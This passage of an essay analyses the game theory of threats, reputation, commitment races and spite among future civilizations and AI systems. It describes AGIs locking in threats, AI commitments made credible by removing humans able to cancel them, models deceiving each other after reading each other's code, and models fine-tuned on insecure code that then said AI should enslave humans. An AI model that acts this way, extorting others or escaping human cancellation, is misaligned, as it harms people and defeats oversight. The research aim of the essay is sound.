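A threatener that can't bind itself in advance may still want to carry out a failed threat to protect its reputation. But an argument by the economist Reinhard Selten seems to show that this would be irrational.

A chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and the chain can respond with a price war, which hurts both of them, or share the market. Fighting the first few rivals can't scare off the rest, although intuitively it should, because the chain has no reason to fight in the last town. No rivals remain to be scared off there, so the chain will share the market, and the last rival knows this. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't affect the twentieth, so the chain shares the market there as well, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. Milgrom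 and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the strange implication that even if the chain had fought every previous rival, the next one would still expect it to share the market.

Selten's argument works only if the rivals are completely certain of the chain's motives, and certain that everyone else is too. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain now has a reason to fight early rivals, because sharing a market even once would reveal that it was ordinary, and every later rival would enter.

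Even a very small suspicion that the chain enjoys fighting can keep rivals out. Suppose a rival will enter only if it thinks the chance of a price war is at most one half. If it enters and the chain fights, later rivals should at least double their estimate of the chance that the chain enjoys fighting. An estimate of one in a thousand can double only about ten times before it reaches certainty. Kreps and Wilson show that with more than ten towns to go, the rivals stay out because even an ordinary chain would fight.

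Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result by assuming that the chain might follow a simple rule, such as always fighting. In their model, rivals enter early on only if they have so much to gain that they would enter even if a price war were certain. As rivals' suspicion that the chain follows such a rule approaches zero, a price war would still discourage later rivals, but price wars become very rare.

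### A threatener with many targets

We can apply the same model to threats by treating a refusal as the rival's entry and a carried-out threat as the price war. Suppose a threatener that can't bind itself makes the threat in Clifton's game to one target after another, while the others watch. If it drops the threat after a refusal, everyone learns that it was bluffing, and later targets pay nothing. If it carries out the threat, it loses 2 but can keep collecting payments of 5. An ordinary target's critical risk is one half, as in the chain-store example, so if targets see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the threatener enjoys carrying out threats, ordinary targets will give in while more than ten encounters remain.

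If all targets were ordinary, the threatener would rarely have to harm anyone. But if one in five is resolute, it has to harm each resolute target or lose its reputation with the others. It loses 2 each time it does so, but each later target will bring it 3.6 on average, so protecting its reputation is worth the loss while many targets remain. It will therefore carry out one threat in five until near the end of the series, even though it cannot commit itself in advance and does not want to hurt anyone.

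A larger harm makes such a reputation easier to establish. When the harm is 1,000, the critical risk is 1/200, so targets need much less evidence to be frightened. The same one-in-a-thousand suspicion is then enough to make ordinary targets give in until only one encounter is left.

The threatener also has to care about later encounters. By Kreps and Wilson's formula, a threatener with these payoffs won't carry out its first failed threat if it values the next encounter less than 2/7 as much as the present one. Groups that are many light-years apart might meet too rarely for reputation to matter, or might never find out what happened to earlier targets. But the threatener can build the same reputation by making repeated demands of a single target, provided it knows what that target stands to gain and lose.

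### A target with many threateners

A target can also try to build a reputation for refusing. Suppose it expects a series of threateners, and all the later ones will stay away if it refuses the first and suffers the harm. If refusing loses it 10 and giving in loses it 5 to each threatener, refusing is worthwhile if it deters at least two later threateners. If the harm is 1,000, refusing has to deter at least 200. Larger harms therefore help threateners build their reputations, but targets must suffer much more to build theirs.

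The most destructive case is a long struggle in which both sides have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson analyse one between a chain store and a single rival, each unsure whether the other will ever yield. In every round, a party that is only pretending to be resolute can give in, which permanently reveals its weakness, or hold out in the hope that the other will give in first. With Clifton's payoffs and a hundred encounters left, their equations imply that the threatener has about a 1 percent chance of giving in during the next encounter, and the target about 0.4 percent. Once such a struggle began, the threatener would probably carry out its threat dozens of times before either side gave in. Both sides must have a long future at stake for this to happen, because a target that expects only one encounter has little reason to hold out.

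Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that they made reputation unusually powerful by assuming a single concession destroys it. They also suspect that a theorist could make such models produce almost any behaviour by choosing the right initial uncertainty. The models therefore show that punishing early refusals can be rational, but only historical evidence can show how often real threateners do it.

### How much will stay hidden

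The amount of harm from both causes depends on how well future agents can understand each other. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects hidden information to be a particular problem between humans and AI systems with similar power. AI systems' capabilities are hard to measure, their inner workings are hard to interpret, and humans and AIs may analyse the same information differently. Two AI systems might find it easier to understand each other. But if they reason differently, they could still disagree about who would yield, even after sharing everything they know.

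Researchers could test this with harmless games. They could give one AI system full access to another's code, ask it to predict which threats the other would give in to, and compare the predictions with what the other system does. The most informative tests would involve systems from different developers, and systems trained to appear more resolute than they are. Small improvements in accuracy could prevent a lot of harm. Suppose one target in five is resolute, and the threatener mistakes only one in a thousand of these for an ordinary target. It then carries out a threat in one encounter in 5,000, instead of the one in five expected if it couldn't tell the targets apart. If each carried-out threat causes 1,000 units of harm, the average harm per encounter falls from 200 to 0.2.

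Such tests would tell us less about vast civilizations, which others may be able to understand only through the resource-intensive simulations that Clifton describes. In the example, knowing exactly which targets are resolute would raise the threatener's average gain from 3.6 to 4, so it would give up at most 0.4 per encounter to run such simulations, however much harm they would prevent. A resolute target would give up far more, because it could avoid a loss of 1,000. But the simulations would not help it if the threatener committed to its threat without looking at the results.

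## Threats carried out because both sides committed too early

A threatener may prefer to commit to carrying out its threat without finding out whether the target will give in, so that the target has to adjust. But the target can also commit to refusing without finding out whether the threatener has committed. If both sides commit before either learns of the other's commitment, the threatener carries out the threat, even though each side was only trying to make the other back down.

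### Why it can pay to know less

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls agents both bullies and cowards if they choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the situation arose. Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless doing so would hurt their reputation too much. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does, so each wants to commit first.

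The standard example is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first driver's payoff is listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver who waits to see what the other does before choosing never crashes. But an opponent who knows this will throw out the steering wheel, and the careful driver will swerve and lose 1 every time. This tactic doesn't work on a driver who wears a blindfold. Schelling made the same point about bargaining by letter. Someone who can't receive messages has an advantage because the other side's commitment can't deter them, but only if the other side knows they can't receive messages.

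The game of Chicken fits disputes in which each side demands something of the other. For example, two groups might claim the same stars, and each might consider binding itself to do something terrible unless the other withdraws.

In Kokotajlo's account, which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An AI that predicted a future rival in enough detail could give in to a commitment that the rival had not yet made. Even thinking about the other side is therefore risky, since an agent may discover that its rival will hold firm and then see no option but to yield. All the agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner, when it knows less.

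Kokotajlo illustrates the danger of binding threats with a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she had been able to make any threat binding. People rarely get into fights of this kind today, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AGIs. An AGI would be better at binding itself, and it might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to worry about its reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

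### How often both sides would commit

Suppose each driver goes straight with probability *p*. The other driver then gets −*p* on average by swerving and (1 − *p*) − 10*p* by going straight. These payoffs are equal when *p* is 1/10, so if both drivers go straight one time in ten, neither can do better by going straight more or less often. This is a *mixed equilibrium*, and the drivers crash in an average of one in 100 encounters. In two other equilibria, one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves, but drivers who have never met may have no way to settle who does which.

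If a crash does *L* units of damage to each driver instead of 10, the same calculation gives a probability of 1/*L* for each driver. They crash with probability 1/*L*², so the average damage to each is *L* × 1/*L*², or 1/*L*. This is 0.1 when *L* is 10 and 0.001 when *L* is 1,000. Average damage therefore falls as crashes become more severe, because the probability of a crash falls faster than the damage from each crash rises.

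This is much less comforting if a crash also does harm *H* to bystanders whom neither driver cares about. The average harm to them per encounter is *H*/*L*², and nothing in the game keeps *H* small. If *L* is 10 and *H* is a million, that average is 10,000.

The target of a threat may care a great deal about the victims while the threatener doesn't. If the harm then grows for the target alone, the average damage doesn't fall. In the mixed equilibrium, each side commits with probability 1 divided by the other side's loss, which leaves the other side indifferent between committing and not. If the target would lose 1,000 and the threatener 10, the threatener commits one time in 1,000 and the target one time in ten. Both commit once in 10,000 encounters, so the target's average loss is 0.1, the same as when it had only 10 to lose.

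The calculation also assumes that each side knows the odds. A driver should go straight if it thinks the chance that the other will too is below 1/*L*. If *L* is 1,000 and each driver puts that chance at 1 in 2,000, both go straight and each loses 1,000. Suppose a share *e* of agents are overconfident in this way, whatever the stakes. Two of them meet with probability *e*², so the average loss from their crashes is *e*²*L*, which grows with the stakes. If one agent in 100 is overconfident, the average loss is 0.1 when *L* is 1,000 and 100 when *L* is a million. Higher stakes should make agents more careful, but if the stakes rise a hundredfold, the damage shrinks only if the share of overconfident agents falls by more than a factor of ten.

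### Incompatible demands

In 1956, Schelling described how both sides in a negotiation could commit too early. He imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If two people bargain face to face, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If they bargain by letter, and the words bind each writer on signing, the letters may cross in the post and leave both people bound to incompatible positions.

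Distance between stars would have the same effect. Suppose two groups live ten light-years apart, and each will bind itself at a random moment in the next century unless it first hears that the other has done so. Both end up bound if they act within ten years of each other, which happens 19 percent of the time. If fear of being second makes them both act within the next 20 years, the chance rises to 75 percent.

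In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni gives a version with AI systems. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands before either sees that the other has done the same, and the successors' demands then total 120 percent of the resource.

Vincent Crawford formalized Schelling's idea in 1982, and Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (2011) explains and simplifies his model. Two bargainers demand shares of a pie at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer privately learns what it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. If both hold firm, neither gets anything. Crawford found that when bargainers are likely to lose a lot by backing down, there are usually some equilibria without disagreement, but when such large losses are unlikely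 enough, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement.

An example in Dutta's version shows why this happens. Suppose each bargainer has a 20 percent chance of getting stuck with their demand and can otherwise back down freely. If both plan to ask for half, either can gain by asking for 60 percent instead. The chance that both get stuck is only 4 percent, and the bargainer who asks for more raises their average share to 52.8 percent because the other usually concedes something. Both bargainers have this incentive, and in one equilibrium they both ask for 60 percent and get 48 percent each on average. Dutta proves that disagreement is possible in every equilibrium if the chance of getting stuck is below one half.

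If future groups' commitments nearly always hold, Crawford's result allows for a peaceful equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that the groups will find it. When each side has a 90 percent chance of getting stuck with its demand, Dutta's version also has an equilibrium in which both sides demand 95 percent of the pie and lose all of it 81 percent of the time.

Dutta also finds cases where disagreement disappears. In one, both sides face the same cost of backing down, which could be anything from zero to more than the whole amount being divided, and they learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to hold firm. Demanding a large share then tends to backfire, because the other side has little reason to concede if it would get only a small share by doing so.

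More parties can make agreement harder. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* considers groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some amount. If everyone has to agree, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only when there are few enough players and the declarations are likely enough to bind. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. But a majority of independent civilizations can't simply impose its decision on one that has its own stars and its own means of causing harm.

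### When the two sides have different ideas of fairness

Agents can also end up in conflict because they tried to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think briefly about commitment races and then change themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

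Suppose two AGIs are dividing 100 stars, and one of them has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains, so it gives each of them 50 stars. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the stars in proportion to the most each AGI could hope to get, which is 100 for one and 50 for the other, so they receive about 67 and 33. If each AGI has locked in the solution that favours it, together they demand about 117 stars, but there are only 100.

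When there is an obvious fair split, people seem to do much better. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students bargain in pairs over 12 euros under three sets of rules. Under one set, both players could irrevocably commit to a minimum share at the same time. Both players' commitments clustered around six euros, although theory suggested that one player's would capture nearly all the gains. In the late rounds these pairs wasted almost nothing, while pairs who couldn't commit kept losing money to rejected offers.

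This is evidence against the idea that the power to commit leads to disaster. However, the students had 16 rounds to learn, and six each was an obvious way to split 12. A civilization that permanently locks in its demands has only one round, and its rival may not measure things in the same units, so there may be no obvious equal split.

AI systems have made fairly compatible demands so far. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models on 38 games. When the models bargained with one another, they mostly demanded between 32 and 51 percent of what was available, whether or not they were cooperative in other games. Two demands at the top of that range would exceed the total by only 2 percentage points. However, these models share much of their training text, so independent civilizations may make less compatible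 demands.

### Conditional and revocable commitments

One remedy is to make commitments depend on each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a version that economists proposed in 2010. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no unconditional commitment by either player leads both to cooperate. But mutual cooperation becomes stable if each player commits to cooperating on condition that the other does too. Similarly, each AI in DiGiovanni's example could commit to taking half if the other made the same commitment.

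Committing to an even split if the other side does the same works well when both sides agree on what counts as half. If they don't, the two AGIs dividing 100 stars could each offer a fair split but insist on its own standard of fairness, and neither offer would be accepted. They would also need a plan for rivals that don't reciprocate. Yielding to those rivals would invite exploitation, but fighting them would lead to the same conflict that the commitment was meant to prevent.

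A party could instead commit to a high demand and promise to revoke it if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni explains that an AI might reject this idea because its rival could demand more if it knew the AI would back down. The AI may therefore stick with an unconditional commitment, and its rival may do so for the same reason.

The Boomerang protocol tries to solve this by adding a delay. The parties publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or one run by an international body, and no commitment binds until a fixed waiting period ends. Before then, each party submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw its commitment. Only the party that published later may make its decision depend on the other's. Suppose two drivers announce a second apart that they will go straight. The later driver can submit a decision to withdraw if the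 earlier one confirms. The earlier driver then confirms and wins without a crash.

The protocol still rewards whoever announces first, but it gives the parties time to notice a clash and look for something better. Its main weakness is that it works only if parties find it hard to commit elsewhere, since anyone who can bind themselves privately can ignore the waiting period. The later driver might also confirm unconditionally, hoping that the earlier one will back down. For groups ten light-years apart, the waiting period would have to last more than a decade for each announcement to arrive before it ended.

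DiGiovanni prefers safe Pareto improvements, which would make the collision less harmful.

### Why transparency can help or hurt

Conditional commitments require each side to see what the other has committed to, but this visibility also gives each side a reason to commit first. A commitment that nobody could see would influence nobody, so there would be no reason to hurry. If every commitment were visible immediately, the slower side would yield rather than make an incompatible commitment, although the faster side might take nearly everything. The risk of incompatible commitments is greatest when each side expects the other to see its commitment eventually but can't yet see the other's.

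Making agents' thoughts visible could add to the pressure to commit early. Kokotajlo worries about situations where many others can observe an agent's reasoning and act on it. The agent then can't bluff, and the longer it thinks before binding itself, the more chances the others have to take advantage. Secrecy may sometimes be safer. Schelling noted that two sides who both fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret so that neither can bind itself by staking its public reputation.

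*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also notes that an AI commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can cancel it. Someone who wants to be believed therefore has a reason to hand control to an AI and remove the people who might have caught a mistake.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that experiments in which language models can read each other's programs before they play have found both cooperation and deception. So access to a rival's code doesn't by itself make agents honest, and an agent that relies on what it reads may be easier to deceive.

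### Whether superintelligence would solve the problem

In April 2025 an online post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could easily avoid this problem. Its main point was that agents don't need to rush. An agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and it can put off reading for as long as it likes while it thinks carefully about what to demand. The post also argued that an agent has more options than a driver in Chicken, because it can ask for a share that leaves enough for a rival who reasons the same way.

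The post proposed a rule to limit the damage if the demands still overlapped a little. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other gets above 49 percent, plus another half point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent, so an overlap of 2 points destroys 6 percent of the pie. The extra half point is meant to deter gambling. Without it, a party could demand 70 percent at no risk to itself, hoping the other side had asked for only 30.

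The rule destroys much more of the resource when the overlap is large. If the two AIs that demanded 60 percent had followed it, each would have ended up with 20 percent, and the other 60 percent would have been destroyed. The rule can destroy at most the whole resource, whereas a threat to create suffering has no such limit.

By 13 April, the author's confidence that the solution worked had fallen to 75 percent, because an agent deciding what to demand might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough for the rival's threats to affect it. Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. A careful agent could add an exception to its policy and give in to any rival that locked in an ultimatum before the rival could have known about the exception. This would avoid a fight with such rivals without encouraging them, since they had already decided. But if careful agents all reason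 this way, rivals benefit from locking in ultimatums without first checking other agents' policies, and the race to commit first returns. The author still thought the rule might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

An agent that refuses an ultimatum can be punishing its rival's earlier decision to issue one, even if the rival has since made itself unresponsive. But a refusal can deter that decision only if the rival had some idea, when it decided, that others would refuse. Even a fairly simple rival might be able to anticipate this, because complex minds may decide using simple procedures that others can imagine. This is plausible for minds that resemble each other, but much less so for minds with nothing in common.

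### Why updateless reasoning may not remove the race

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, so it might seem to have no need to race to commit first. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they can tell that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $450 on average. After heads, most people would see nothing to gain by paying and would keep their money, but an updateless agent would pay.

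In Chicken, however, the policy that looks best in advance depends on what the agent believes at that point. If it expects 95 percent of drivers to swerve when it always goes straight, that policy is worth 0.45 on average. A policy of looking first and responding would be worth 0.9 if the other drivers ignored the policy, but −1 if they all exploited it. An agent that fears exploitation will therefore go straight whatever it sees, and two such agents will crash if they meet.

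Each fact about a rival helps an agent respond better, but if the agent bases its choice on that fact, the rival may be able to steer that choice. The agent can't escape this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would also depend on what it had learned.

Defenders of updateless reasoning reply that an updateless agent never has reason to avoid information, since it can react as its earlier self would have wanted. This is true, but the earlier self had to choose those reactions using its starting beliefs, and no known rule for choosing reactions works whatever those beliefs are.

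Greater intelligence may help less here than elsewhere. More computing power makes it easier for a program to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself, and bargaining with an equally capable rival may be more like playing a copy. Still, agents might be able to study bargaining in general fairly safely, and put off asking what any particular rival would do until they have a good policy. Whether they would think of this before they commit depends a lot on how their designers prepared them.

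### What would settle the question

The most useful experiments would measure how blind commitments change with the stakes. Researchers could let AI systems bind themselves in harmless games before seeing each other's demands, then raise the losses from a collision. If a hundredfold increase in losses cut the share of systems making overconfident demands by much more than a factor of ten, average damage would fall as the stakes rose. If the share barely changed, the result from Chicken would offer little reassurance. The games should include some without an obvious fair split, like the one with 100 stars.

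A theoretical result could be more decisive. If someone found a way of deciding which information to act on that was safe for agents with almost any starting beliefs, capable agents would have good reason to adopt it, and the race to commit first might largely disappear. A proof that no such method exists would mean that safety depends on what agents believe when they first become able to make binding commitments. Developers could influence those beliefs in AI systems.

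The risk also depends on whether agents can check each other's commitments faster than they can make new ones. On Earth, better engineering may make this possible. Between stars, the speed of light sets a minimum delay, so groups that want a shared system for announcing and withdrawing commitments would do best to agree on one before they spread out.

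## Which groups would have reason to threaten

Early commitments, hidden information and reputation explain how a threat can end in harm, but a group first has to think threats are worth making. That depends on what it could win, what it would lose by carrying out a threat that failed, how much it minds causing harm, and how vulnerable it is to retaliation.

In Clifton's game, the threatener wins 5 if the target gives in. Let *C* be everything the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, including its distress at the harm and any retaliation. On average, it gains by threatening if the chance that the target gives in is above *C*/(5 + *C*). This is 2/7 when *C* is 2, as before. If distress at the harm adds 3 to *C* and expected retaliation adds 5, *C* is 10 and the chance has to be above 2/3.

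*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of how much exposure to retaliation can matter. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. By the reasoning above, she gains on average if Bob's chance of paying is above 1/3. If Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers, a failed threat costs her $2,500. She then gains on average only if his chance of paying is above 5/7.

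### Six kinds of threatener

The simplest case is the monument builders, who always want more stars and don't mind the suffering itself. Forethought gives two reasons such groups could become more common. Very rich people may turn to whichever of their desires fades most slowly as they get more, and people who reflect with the help of advanced AI may be more likely to adopt moral views that value every extra galaxy as much as the first.

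Rival states also want more, but they are usually exposed to retaliation, and many of their citizens would object to atrocities. Their leaders may be less exposed than the state. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the dangers of extreme ideologies, points out that autocrats may suffer none of the losses from a war they start. If a ruler enjoys the whole gain of 5 but feels only a tenth of the loss of 2, the ruler gains on average from making a threat when the target has more than a 1 in 26 chance of giving in. Democracies fight each other much less often than other pairs of states do, which fits this explanation, although scholars dispute the reason.

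Some rulers also have personalities that make threats more attractive. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history. A sadist enjoys the harm, while a psychopath doesn't mind it and tends to take extreme risks, so the chance of refusal or retaliation is less of a deterrent. A narcissist may find backing down so humiliating that the threat is believable without any other commitment.

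Little direct evidence links these traits to making threats. Althaus and Baumann cite a study in which people with more of these traits were more likely to use "hard tactics" at work, including threats of punishment. In another study, antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common in a group of offenders as in a comparison group, and 45 percent of the offenders had been convicted of robbery or extortion. We can't infer much about heads of state from either study. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. They worry most about people who are cruel and manipulative but control their impulses, since such people rarely end up in prison or therapy, where researchers could study them.

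Fanatical movements are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are willing to use any means. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts such movements as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Retaliation may not deter people who expect a reward in heaven. The essay also suggests that fanatics' threats are easier to believe than their promises, because everyone knows they think their enemies deserve to suffer.

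This makes fanatics both ineffective at extortion and dangerous. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) notes that blackmail works best when the target expects to be harmed if and only if it refuses. Suppose the target is sure that fanatics will inflict a loss of 10 if it refuses, but thinks there is an even chance they will do so even if it pays 5. Paying then loses it 10 on average, the same as refusing. If it trusts them any less than that, it does better to refuse. Fanatics could therefore carry out a large share of their threats because their targets see no point in paying.

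AI systems with goals unlike ours mostly resemble the builders. An AI acting for people takes on the aims of whoever controls it, so one that serves a fanatic may be worse than one that ignores us. Even an AI serving decent people could be too aggressive. Clifton warns that an AI trained on human behaviour may copy biases that make people more prone to conflict than they would want to be on reflection. For example, negotiators often overestimate how much one side must lose for the other to gain.

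| Actor | What it can win | Loss from carrying out a threat | How much it minds the harm | Exposure to threats in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent groups that always want more | A lot | Resources it would rather use | Not at all | Its own projects |
| Rival states or blocs | Territory, concessions | High for the state, often low for rulers | Depends on citizens and their influence | High |
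| Leaders with sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic traits | Power, status | Falls mostly on others | Little, and sadists enjoy it | High, but they may ignore it |
| Fanatical or vengeful movements | Victory; compromise is worth little | Seems small beside the cause | Thinks enemies deserve it | Low if they don't fear death |
| AI systems with goals unlike ours | Depends on the goal, often a lot | Resources it would rather use | Usually not at all | Whatever its goal requires |
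| AI systems acting for people | Whatever their users want | Falls on users | As much as users do, if it learned their values | Same as their users |

### Why caring about suffering is a disadvantage

In Forethought's example of extortion, Bob can't respond to Alice's threat to mistreat animals by making the same threat, because she doesn't care about animals and he would hate to carry it out.

In Clifton's game, a threatener that is indifferent to suffering has a greater advantage the worse the threatened suffering is. Suppose a group minds suffering as much as its target does. If it threatens to cause suffering worth 10, it gains 5 if the target gives in and loses 12 if the target refuses, so it gains on average only if the chance of the target giving in is above 12/17, or 71 percent. If the suffering is worth 1,000, the chance has to be above 99.5 percent. For an indifferent threatener,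 the chance has to be above only 2/7, or 29 percent, in both cases.

However, the builders' neighbours could threaten to knock down monuments instead of threatening to cause suffering. They don't mind knocking down monuments, so they would then need only the same 2/7 as the builders. So if groups that care about suffering make fewer threats, as Forethought suspects people with the right values may, this will be largely because of their scruples, which not every such group is guaranteed to have. A group that judged actions purely by how much suffering resulted might feel obliged to extort stars from the builders, if it would use the stars to prevent more suffering than the extortion risked.

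Such a group would still be easier to deter. If the builders can answer an attack on their monuments with suffering worth 1,000, the neighbours stand to lose 1,002 and again need to be 99.5 percent sure that the builders will give in. The builders have less to fear because they can't lose more monuments than they have, whereas someone with enough resources can always create more suffering. If all their monuments are worth 50 to them, retaliation raises their possible loss from 2 to 52, and they need to be 91 percent sure that the neighbours will give in, which would still prevent a lot of threats.

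The neighbours also have to make their retaliation believable, since knocking down monuments afterwards wouldn't undo any suffering. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. The essay also considers a version in which Alice's button takes $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. If all ten would retaliate together, she has less to gain from extorting any one of them and just as much to lose, but otherwise she can deal with them separately.

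A group whose values nobody else shares might still get help from allies who object to extortion itself, though not from those who object only to a particular harm. An agent that could end up either making threats or receiving them has a selfish reason to object to extortion. It loses that reason once it becomes confident that nobody can threaten it, so indifferent groups with little to lose are the hardest to recruit as allies.

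### When conflict has no cost

The threateners discussed so far want to avoid carrying out their threats. But an AI might lose nothing by taking part in a conflict that we would consider terrible, a possibility Clifton calls "Conflict isn't Costly". One reason could be spite, which *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions.

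Suppose the threatener values each unit of the target's loss at *s*. In Clifton's game, carrying out the threat then brings it −2 + 10*s* instead of −2. It still loses 1 if *s* is 0.1, but it gains if *s* is above 0.2, so it will then carry out the threat even if it hasn't committed itself to doing so. In that case, the argument that rational parties who meet once don't carry out threats no longer works.

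For larger harms, much less spite is enough. If the target would lose 1,000, the threatener gains whenever *s* is above 0.002. If the target would lose only 10, a spite of 0.002 changes the threatener's payoff from −2 to −1.98, a difference too small to notice. Spite too weak to matter in ordinary disputes could therefore be decisive when the stakes are astronomical, if the threatener values harm in proportion to its size.

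Spite also weakens the argument that there is always a better deal. If *s* is 0.01 and the harm is 1,000, the threatener gets 8 from carrying out the threat but only about 5 from a payment of 5, so it would need a payment of almost 8. If the target has less than that to give, no deal is better for both of them than the harm. A policy of refusal doesn't deter such a threatener either, because it gains from carrying out the threat when the target refuses.

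Clifton describes two extreme cases: an agent that wants the opposite of whatever its opponent wants, and one that would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. He considers both "prima facie quite unlikely". He expects milder versions of these preferences to matter because they make agents more willing to risk a conflict that could start for some other reason. A taste for risk has a similar effect.

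An agent that would cause the harm even if it had no demands is offering to hold back in return for a concession, which isn't really a threat on the definition used here. Vengeful agents are closer to ordinary threateners, because they want to hurt the target only after it has wronged them. They may count a refusal as a wrong, and if they do, the demand creates the danger. War can also make agents want to harm others, since, as Baumann observes, extreme conflict tends to strengthen sadism, tribalism and the desire for revenge.

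*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey suggesting that the wish to punish extends beyond a few tyrants. The analysis included 1,084 people from six countries who met the inclusion criteria. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent agreed that people should create hell if it didn't exist, chose "forever" as the right length of extreme punishment for the most evil people, and thought at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent gave all three answers. The essay warns that many respondents contradicted themselves, that the samples weren't representative, and that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable. Agreeing in an online survey also doesn't show that someone would give up anything to make it happen.

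### How AI systems could become spiteful

Macé and colleagues describe four ways that training could produce spite.

First, spite can pay off by frightening others. If developers train AI systems together on games like Chicken, opponents may yield more often to a system that is visibly spiteful.

Spite can also directly help a system get selected, if developers keep whichever system does best relative to the others. Suppose three systems would each score 10, and one of them gives up 1 point to lower each rival's score by 3. It wins with 9 against 7, although everyone's score has fallen. Choosing systems by their absolute scores would remove this incentive.

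An AI could also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when it does them no good. Or it could learn a reasonable behavior and apply it too widely, as people may do with revenge. Deterrence probably explains why humans evolved a desire for revenge, but Macé and colleagues cite a review which found that people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. Training might not correct this. If AI systems cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever, none of them betrays another, so the punishment never happens and the developers never find out that it is too harsh.

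The Center on Long-Term Risk has since widened its concern from conflict to malice in general. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) covers spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness whether or not there is a conflict. It treats a persona as a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in the text a language model learns from, so training a model to show one trait may bring out the others. According to the agenda, if an AI has to end up with the wrong goals, it would be much better for it to be indifferent to us than malicious.

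Some experiments support the idea that traits come in bundles. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models, including GPT-4o, to write insecure code without telling the user, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, and in some cases they gave misaligned answers to as many as half of the questions. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intent mattered more than the code. In a later experiment, training GPT-4.1 merely to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture led to misaligned answers about 16 percent of the time. These results show that a model can easily start to sound malicious, but not that it would give up anything to hurt an opponent, which is what the spite term measures.

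It is also unclear how long such traits would last. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents usually try to keep them, so reducing spite slightly early on might reduce it indefinitely. This early reduction works only if developers can predict which motives training will produce and how those motives will develop into lasting goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025) concedes that strong enough training might produce certain traits whatever persona a model started with, and that superintelligent systems might have personas that people can't understand intuitively.

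Removing spite from an AI that shares human values could have a downside, since rivals might offer the AI worse deals if they knew it had no desire for revenge. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may be unable to see the change or may have already made their commitments. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to hurt.

### AI systems that change their own goals

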